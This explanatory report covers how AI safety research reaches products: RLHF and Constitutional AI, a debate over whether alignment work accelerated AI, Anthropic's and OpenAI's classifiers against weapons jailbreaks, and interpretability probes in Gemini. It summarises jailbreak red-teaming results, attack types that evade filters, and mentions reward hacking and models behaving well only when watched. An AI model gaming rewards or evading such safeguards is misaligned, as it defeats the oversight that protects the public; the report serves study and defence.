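RLHF needs tens of thousands of human judgements, and nobody can read through them all to find out what a model will learn from them. The model can also learn the wrong thing. At Anthropic, raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgements of harm with about ten written principles, called a constitution.

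Their training has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful receives a harmful request, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi, and usually complies. It is then prompted to criticise its answer under one of the principles, and then to rewrite it. The new version might explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and could be illegal. These steps are repeated several times with principles drawn at random, and a fresh model is then trained to imitate the final versions.

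The second stage follows RLHF, except that an AI model judges harmfulness. It sees two answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. People still compare answers for helpfulness. The reward model learns from both sets of comparisons, and the chatbot trains against it as before.

In tests with paid raters, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because raters were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the method was partly intended to reduce evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and think a wider group should write them in future.

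The leading companies now publish much longer rules of this kind, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Outsiders can compare a chatbot's behaviour with the published rules but cannot see how the company trains on them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) lists compliance with such a specification among the measures that have improved as models have become more capable. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that models have arguably passed the point where human supervision alone could keep them safe. In his view, alignment has kept improving despite the limits of RLHF, partly because current models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others.

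Some of the current work is never published. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI on tasks people cannot easily check, says he publishes less than he used to. Some of the work is applying an obvious technique and solving mundane problems specific to the company's training system. Publishing other results would reveal proprietary information, or would help competitors so much that he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing them. One simple improvement he mentions is fixing the automated tasks used to train models so that the models have fewer ways to cheat.

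### Whether it made chatbots safer or just more useful

A critic can accept this history and still say that RLHF shipped because it made chatbots pleasant to use. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said of Sparrow: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, goes further. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he says little distinguishes the papers that led to InstructGPT from the work of "a prescient capabilities-maximizer", someone who wanted only to make AI more powerful. He thinks much of the later work on harmlessness protected companies' reputations and restricted political speech.

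In the discussion under Ngo's post, Marks replied that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will also make the products more valuable. Another participant argued that a company risks lawsuits and regulation if it deploys a model it cannot align. On this view, the research reached users because it was commercially valuable, and that should not count against it.

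Training on human feedback is still a safety method even if it also helps to sell products. But its success is little evidence of how well safety research reaches products when customers cannot see the benefit. Buyers notice immediately if a chatbot ignores instructions, but they would not notice if it behaved well only when there were signs that it was being watched, and they would have no reason to pay more for one that behaved well all the time.

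The protection is also incomplete. Barak lists three problems that developers have not fully solved: adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing what the task was meant to achieve. He thinks alignment is improving, but too slowly for the higher stakes of more capable models, and that it is still far from the reliability and security that high-stakes uses require. By his own description, his graphs are drawings of his intuitions, and he works for a company that sells these models, so his list of failures is more persuasive than his claim that alignment is improving. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, is similarly cautious about RLHF, which he helped to create, and rejects the idea that progress on it automatically means progress on alignment.

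### The dispute over speeding up AI

Ngo makes a more serious charge. He argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more powerful while working in the name of safety. His main example is RLHF, but he also points to the growth of language models. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, justified building larger models partly by arguing that alignment research needed models capable enough to learn from feedback. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, then moved to DeepMind and helped persuade it to build its own large language models. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a system that could look things up online. Some people had joined the WebGPT project because they thought it would make models more honest. The launch of ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI.

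How much of this to blame on RLHF depends first on whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without it. Christiano thinks a chatbot trained only to imitate good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Ngo replies that human raters preferred the small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger. He describes the larger model as having had supervised fine-tuning, the kind of imitation training Christiano has in mind, but the larger model in that comparison had received no such training.

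In a more relevant comparison, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate written answers, and contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. Training on human comparisons therefore improved substantially on imitation alone. Participants in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed about whether the difference was large enough to determine whether a product succeeded. One pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and had apparently been trained without RLHF, although that account of its training was an outsider's guess. Another thought ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was free and had a convenient chat window.

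In the same discussion, a critic of RLHF research guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, and put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion. The other side replied that an increase of 2–5% might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and that cancelling ChatGPT's release might have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up AI several times as much per dollar as the average investment, and also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. These figures are all guesses from early 2023 and cover the first wave of money. AI spending has since grown far beyond the amounts discussed.

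Defenders of RLHF research have also argued that if researchers hold back now, unused computing power and easy improvements will accumulate (an "overhang") and later cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in progress. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to whichever part of AI they wanted to work on, each assuming that some other bottleneck would limit the damage. Marks agrees on this point and calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". A commenter defended a narrower version, in which starting early slows progress once models become dangerous, because less unused computing power will have accumulated by then.

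Marks's main reply is that Ngo counts the costs of alignment research but treats its benefits as close to zero. He argues that today's models could do a great deal of harm but mostly refrain, that they reason in ordinary language people can monitor, and that they can help with loosely defined work such as investigating another model's behaviour. He thinks this is probably due in large part to building AI from language models, which safety researchers encouraged. Marks does alignment research at Anthropic and openly says that he is defending his own career. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.

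Neither of them claims to have added up the costs and benefits, and Ngo does not think anyone can do so reliably. He is not even confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. He says he is confident that people whose work tends to achieve the opposite of what they intended cannot be trusted with great power, and that a community that does not hold such people to account cannot be trusted either. During the discussion, someone pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and a severe critic of most alignment work, had praised an early paper that used human feedback to train a model to summarise text, because it measured how the method broke down under too much optimisation. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

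### Whether companies would have done it anyway

The idea of learning from human preferences predates the safety community's work on it. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work published in 2012 and 2014. The earlier systems handled small problems, with simple movements or hand-designed features. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. A company that wanted an obedient chatbot could have found the older papers and done the same.

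In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. His critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that no capabilities-focused laboratory, except possibly Anthropic, had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. DeepMind's version was not independent either, since Irving, who had come from OpenAI's safety team, led it.

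Christiano's position protects him from blame but also denies him credit. If companies would have developed RLHF at the same time without alignment researchers, those researchers neither sped up AI nor made chatbots safer. His critic made this point, and Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is a fair description of most scientific contributions, but it applies to the harm as well. If the community brought RLHF forward by two years, it is responsible for both better-behaved chatbots and faster commercial growth over that period.

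Critics of safety research similarly cannot claim both that the community's work never reaches products and, as Ngo does, that the community supplied a key ingredient of the most successful AI product of its time. If they accept Ngo's claim, they must limit their complaint to runtime safeguards or to everything the community has done since.

Ngo's discussion also includes an argument that safety researchers would do more good by working on problems that are hard to demonstrate and that no customer complains about. Companies already have reasons to fix obvious faults that annoy customers, so outside help speeds up those fixes but adds little in the long run. One reply was that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on it but not obvious enough for the world to wait until it is solved, in which case earlier progress does help. But if the argument is right, researchers who follow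 it will choose the problems whose solutions companies have least reason to put into products, and the community's transfer rate will fall because of a sensible decision about where to work.

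## Classifiers that block help with weapons

A filter that stops other people from building weapons gives an ordinary customer no visible benefit and sometimes blocks the customer's own harmless questions. Anthropic has run such a filter since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety researchers designed the method, called Constitutional Classifiers, and published it about four months before the launch. The filter counts as deployed safety infrastructure even in the narrow sense, because it runs while people are using the product. OpenAI has described similar safeguards of its own.

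Both companies already trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could get past the refusals with prompting techniques called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a time when such jailbreaks were "easy for almost anyone to use". After consulting biosecurity experts, the company concluded that an amateur trying to make a weapon of mass destruction would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore tried to make universal jailbreaks rare and difficult to develop, and accepted that its models might sometimes give a single harmful answer.

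### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a design that starts with a list of rules in plain English. The list is called a constitution, like the principles in Constitutional AI, but it sorts subjects into allowed and forbidden instead of telling a chatbot how to behave. The rules on chemical weapons allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbid acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The classifiers need the allowed list because without it they block too much harmless material near the forbidden subjects.

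A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions on every subject in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software multiplies these examples by translating, rewording and disguising them, and a language model generates further attacks. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations, and train two classifiers on all this material.

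One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. This is more complicated than checking only finished answers, but users expect to see text appear as the chatbot writes it.

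The training penalty works as it does for the reward model in RLHF, but it applies at every token. During training, the researchers gradually replace the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far in the answer. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single high estimate ends the answer.

To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic reported that training a classifier against newly found attacks took 30–40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, but deploying it in the product could take days.

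### The first tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 of them actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would get answers to all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against the details that an unguarded model usually gives. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got even half of those details on all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product.

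Sharma and colleagues also measured how much protection the classifiers added to safety training. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and a model trained to refuse did so about 14% of the time. Using classifiers to check requests cut this to 2%, and checking answers as well cut it to 0.5%. The attackers had written these prompts to get past trained refusals as well as classifiers, so trained refusals probably do better against people who ask directly.

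A second version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed subjects, and rules that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on 5,681 computer-generated attacks that used techniques missing from its training examples. It blocked more than 95% of them, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. With rules covering the wider range of weapons, the same method refused about 1.7% of traffic. The best evidence from human attackers therefore came from a system too restrictive to sell, and the researchers had tested the more usable version only against automated attacks.

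A public challenge partly filled this gap. Contestants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 contestants got past the classifiers, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic cautioned that the challenge tested earlier classifiers, and that the smaller ones it put into production might be less robust. Outside testers have also found failures in later versions.

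### Why false alarms decide what ships

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag 95 of the real attempts. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags will be correct.

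At five minutes per flag, checking one day's flags would take about 840 hours, the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers. If the system refuses automatically instead, it wrongly refuses about 10,000 people a day. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop four more harmful conversations, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare 5,000 people. The company would hear from many of those 5,000 if they were refused, but it would probably never learn about the four harmful conversations if it missed them.

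At 10 million conversations a day, the published refusal rates of 44% and 0.38% mean 4.4 million and 38,000 refusals a day. If checking adds 23.7% to the computing needed, checking all 10 million takes about as much computing as answering another 2.4 million, and a company has to check every conversation to stop 95.

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users get blocked. When Anthropic retrained a classifier against new attacks, the false-alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most customers never ask such questions and might not notice the filter, but a biologist who does could have about one in five blocked.

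### The launch in May 2025

Anthropic's safety policy requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule it out and wanted to practise running the protections before it definitely needed them. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. Their rules distinguished between forbidden uses, uses that might be legitimate but were relevant to weapons, and clearly permitted uses.

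The company tested the classifiers before release on several sets of questions:

- On two public sets of questions related to dangerous biology, they blocked 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic did not expect 100%, because the compilers of both sets had left out the most hazardous material.
- They blocked every prompt from an internal trial that had measured how far a model could help somebody plan an attack.
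- They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions.
- They blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had extracted substantial detail in earlier testing. The prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack blocked 93.1% of the same collection.

These results show good coverage of known attacks, but they are weaker evidence of protection against a determined person who keeps trying new ones. The company therefore also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, searches public forums and black markets for them, and runs slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which is a modest claim for a safeguard against catastrophe.

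Constitutional Classifiers took about four months to get from the first paper to a deployed product, while training on human feedback took about five years to get from the first paper to ChatGPT. The researchers who developed the classifiers worked for the company that owned the product, and they did the work to meet a commitment in its safety policy, so the design was intended for that product before they published it.

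### Making the filter cheaper

A pair of classifiers that check requests and answers separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair.

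To save compute, a classifier that uses less of it checks everything first and passes doubtful cases to a more compute-intensive classifier, which makes the decision. The first classifier can flag more cases because its flags only trigger the second check and don't cause refusals by themselves.

In the original version of this arrangement, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If a second-stage check takes 1 unit of compute, then 100 exchanges take about 33 units for the first stage and 10 for the second, or 43 instead of the 100 needed to run the second-stage check on every exchange. Measured compute fell further, by a factor of 5.4. Newer classifiers and better engineering accounted for much of the reduction, since the updated second-stage classifier alone used a third as much compute as its predecessor.

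The latest version uses an activation probe for the first check. The probe uses numbers that the chatbot's own model has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. In the invented example, that would be about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals a day.

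| System | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Activation probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

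The fall in the cost of running the classifiers is the most convincing result. If the earlier system added about the 23.7% measured in 2025 to the cost of running the model, the latest one adds less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the classifiers and the models they guard have changed since that measurement.

The new over-refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the system with separate checks, which is the closer comparison. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the reduction look sevenfold. The two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

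The evidence on robustness is even weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the earlier system's rate. Even if the new system were no better, they would find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that each discovery is independent. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards during the series of tests. The new system is probably at least as hard to break as the old one, and it costs a small fraction as much to run, so a company has much less reason to switch it off.

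Safety researchers adapted an existing idea, following a check that uses little compute with one that uses more, to language models and showed that it held up against people trying to break it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on the same problem, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which used quick tests to discard most of the picture.

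### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could search the web and run code. The label applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model could do this and applied safeguards as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and used classifiers and a monitoring model to check conversations continuously. Fortune (2025) also lists systems that flagged potentially unsafe requests for expert review.

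OpenAI reported that the trained refusals prevented bad outputs for 88% and 97% of the inputs in two test sets, and reported 84% for the monitor on a third. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each company wrote its own questions and decided for itself what counted as harmful. A block rate is also of little use without the rate at which the filter refuses harmless requests, since a filter that refuses everything blocks 100% of attacks.

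Both companies use a check that takes little compute followed by one that takes more, but OpenAI's first check is simpler. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it detects whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's first check detects attempts to get harmful information. A pupil's homework on cells would go to OpenAI's second check but should pass Anthropic's first one. Topics are easier to recognise than intentions, so OpenAI's first check should miss less but send more conversations to the second. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, writes that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 keeps this arrangement and adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check determines whether it should continue.

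Outsiders have had unusually good access to OpenAI's safeguards. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute began testing the biological protections of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models without some guardrails, internal policy guidance and the monitoring models' written reasoning. It also turned off some protections so the testers could attack others separately.

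### When the filter became too broad

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model to date. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, since the model could help with real laboratory science and well-resourced groups might want that help. So it widened the filter to cover most of biology and chemistry, and added classifiers for hacking and for attempts to copy the model. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of being refused. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but far more often than the narrow filters had intervened.

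Users noticed the over-blocking. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes it as a running joke and mentions reports of sessions that stopped mid-task. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one founder's account of his own customers, but those customers can easily switch to another model.

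In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow many more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to a weaker model in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. The company acknowledged that professional biologists still couldn't use the model for research or drug development.

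The crude filter had a commercial purpose as well as a safety one. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. A company that won't release a model without a filter has two reasons to pay for research on better filters. Having a filter lets it sell the model sooner, and it then loses money on every false alarm. Neither reason applies to a company that would have released the model without a filter.

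The classifiers have also caught real requests. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they flagged a request to draft a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. The user had links to a military research institute and tried less restricted models after Claude refused. Anthropic described five such biology cases and banned the accounts, but said it could not "assert that they intended harm" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). The cases are evidence that the classifiers work on live traffic, but they don't show how much harm was prevented, because some or all of the scientists may have been doing legitimate research.

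### What the filters do not cover

Many models fall outside these protections. In May 2025 Anthropic put the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 but not on Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it judged was not near the ASL-3 threshold. This makes sense if the weaker model can't help with weapons, but that depends on the test being right, and the user who tried less restricted models in 2026 evidently thought they might be useful. Access through another company is less of a gap than it is for ordinary filters, because Anthropic says it runs the classifiers consistently in other companies' environments too.

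Researchers on vaccines or dangerous pathogens often need information that the classifiers block, so Anthropic exempts organisations it has vetted from some of the classifiers and monitors their use. By 2026 it had a regular application process for these exemptions, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to a verification programme. Exemptions reduce false alarms for the people most affected by them, but an attacker could steal an exempt organisation's passwords or access keys, so the company watches for leaks.

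The filters also leave out most harms. The May 2025 protections covered only weapons of mass destruction, not harms such as fraud, harassment or bad medical advice. Even for those weapons, Anthropic did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. It accepted weaker protection against attackers who need only a little help, or who choose a kind of weapon it had not prepared for. The filters are therefore less likely to stop a malicious expert who lacks one detail than an amateur who needs guidance throughout.

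The largest gap is in models whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, are released for anyone to download. The classifiers are separate programs that run on the developer's computers, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave them out. The developer can publish a filter with the model and require its use in the licence, but has no technical way to enforce this. It also can't see the conversations, so it can't ban users or update the filter after somebody finds a jailbreak. The person running the model can remove activation probes too. Trained-in refusals come with the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them.

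A company that keeps its weights private faces the same problem if somebody steals them. Anthropic warned that stolen weights could let people use its models without any of these protections, and it introduced more than 100 security controls alongside the classifiers. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a large model slow to copy. A rival can also train its own model on Claude's answers and release the copy without filters, so the classifiers on Fable 5 check for attempts to copy the model as well as for questions about weapons. If an equally capable model becomes available for download, a filter on Claude will stop only people who don't know about the alternative or can't run it.

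## Interpretability research and its use in products

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it. Interpretability is the largest subject in the conference count, but very little of the work is used in products. The clearest exception is the activation probe. Anthropic uses one as the first check in its weapons filters, and Google has put others into Gemini.

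The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that interpretability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a model meets a safety condition) "have seen little use to date in production systems", whereas adversarial training is "almost ubiquitously used". For the claim about little use, it cites a 2024 proposal for AI with mathematical safety guarantees and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies, non-profits and universities. Neither is a survey of what companies use in production. The claim was probably right when the review appeared in January 2025, but by February 2026 probes were an exception.

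A method can be widely used without working well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense" and cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need examples of an attack before they can train against it, so attackers keep finding new attacks.

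### Sparse autoencoders

While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations or internal state. Researchers first looked for single numbers that matched single concepts, such as one that was high whenever the text was about cats. They found that a concept is usually spread over many numbers, and that each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It works as follows:

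1. Researchers record the internal states at one layer of the model while it processes a large body of text.
2. The autoencoder converts each state into a much longer list of candidate concepts, called latents. There may be more than 100,000 of them, nearly all zero for any given token.
3. Each latent has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the original state. The autoencoder multiplies every active latent by its direction and adds the results together to rebuild the state.
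4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce a penalty with two parts.
5. Researchers, or a language model working for them, read the passages where a latent is most active and guess what it stands for.

The penalty in step 4 is:

penalty = (squared error of the rebuilt state) + λ × (number of active latents)

The constant λ sets how strongly training favours using fewer active latents. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the state exactly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for two active latents and 0.1 for one, so training favours using the third alone. Researchers hope this latent corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as "request for a weapon".

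Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples, so they can find concepts that nobody was looking for. The lack of labels also makes it hard to tell whether the concepts are right. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview, gives the example of a latent that researchers had labelled "God" but that could also be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known concepts, and their autoencoders recovered only 9% of those concepts.

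### Google DeepMind's test and its change of plan

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of recognising harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when a jailbreak disguises it. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

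The team compared classifiers built on the autoencoder's latents with a linear probe, which draws a dividing line directly through the model's internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, the probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less affected by accidental patterns in its training data.

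Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's rebuilt states. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original states, so the autoencoder was losing information about harm. Further training on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap between single latents and the linear probe.

The autoencoders were useful for finding mistakes in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this clue, which presumably improved the linear probes too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders. Even so, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

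Most other results are similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the apparent advantages of autoencoders with simpler methods. In their commentary, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare against. In contrast, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that classifiers using each latent's highest value across the text outperformed ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from this technique on their task, perhaps because the model had already gathered the evidence of harm at the end of the prompt.

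Marks, the Anthropic researcher who defended alignment work against Ngo, thinks the DeepMind test measured the wrong thing. He argues that even an autoencoder that split a model's states perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better classifier, because there was never a strong reason to think that relying on a few concepts would help. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that recognising harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large performance gap suggests the autoencoder has missed the relevant concept. Marks is right that the test can't settle whether the concepts are real, but the performance gap is what matters to someone deciding what to put in a product.

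### How a probe draws the line

A linear probe multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the probe has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The state (1.5, 0.5) then has a score of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. The state (0.5, 1) has a score of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which gives 27%. If the developer sets the threshold at 50%, the probe flags the first state and passes the second, and the states with a score of zero form the dividing line. Training moves this line by adjusting the weights and the constant until the probabilities match labelled examples as well as possible.

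The simplest probe averages the weighted sums over all the tokens in a prompt before adding the constant, which fails on long prompts. Suppose ten tokens like the first one, each with a weighted sum of 2.5, appear among 990 tokens whose sums are zero. The average is 0.025, the score is −0.975, and the probability is back to 27%. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring token catches the attack, but it also raises a false alarm whenever one stray token scores high, and there are many chances for that in a prompt of a million tokens.

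A compromise is to average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and use the highest average. In the example, the ten harmful tokens still give 82%, while one stray token among zeros gives 32% and passes.

### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, describes how Google DeepMind developed this idea for its own product. Four of its seven authors had also worked on the autoencoder study. The team wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because security engineers and attackers ask similar questions. The test prompts included attacks spread over several turns of conversation, known jailbreaks, and harmful requests placed in or around software code averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

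The team chose a threshold by giving a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question. It used these weights because, as with the weapons filters, attacks are very rare in real traffic. The table compares two probes with three language models that the team prompted to do the same job. "Disguised attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

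| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Probe the team selected | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.50% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
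| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |

The selected probe uses a refined version of the ten-token average and catches nearly all the long attacks that were previously missed. The alternative, training a probe directly on long prompts, cost 22 times as much in the team's experiments. Flash and Pro had a lower weighted error than any probe in the paper's results, contrary to the claim in one passage that the best probe outperforms all the language models. The margins of error are wide, so a safer reading is that the best probe is about as good as the language models.

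The probe's advantage in cost is much clearer, since it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same check. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the pair had a lower error than either had alone, though these margins overlap too. But the probe missed more than 40% of the disguised attacks, and the team acknowledges that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

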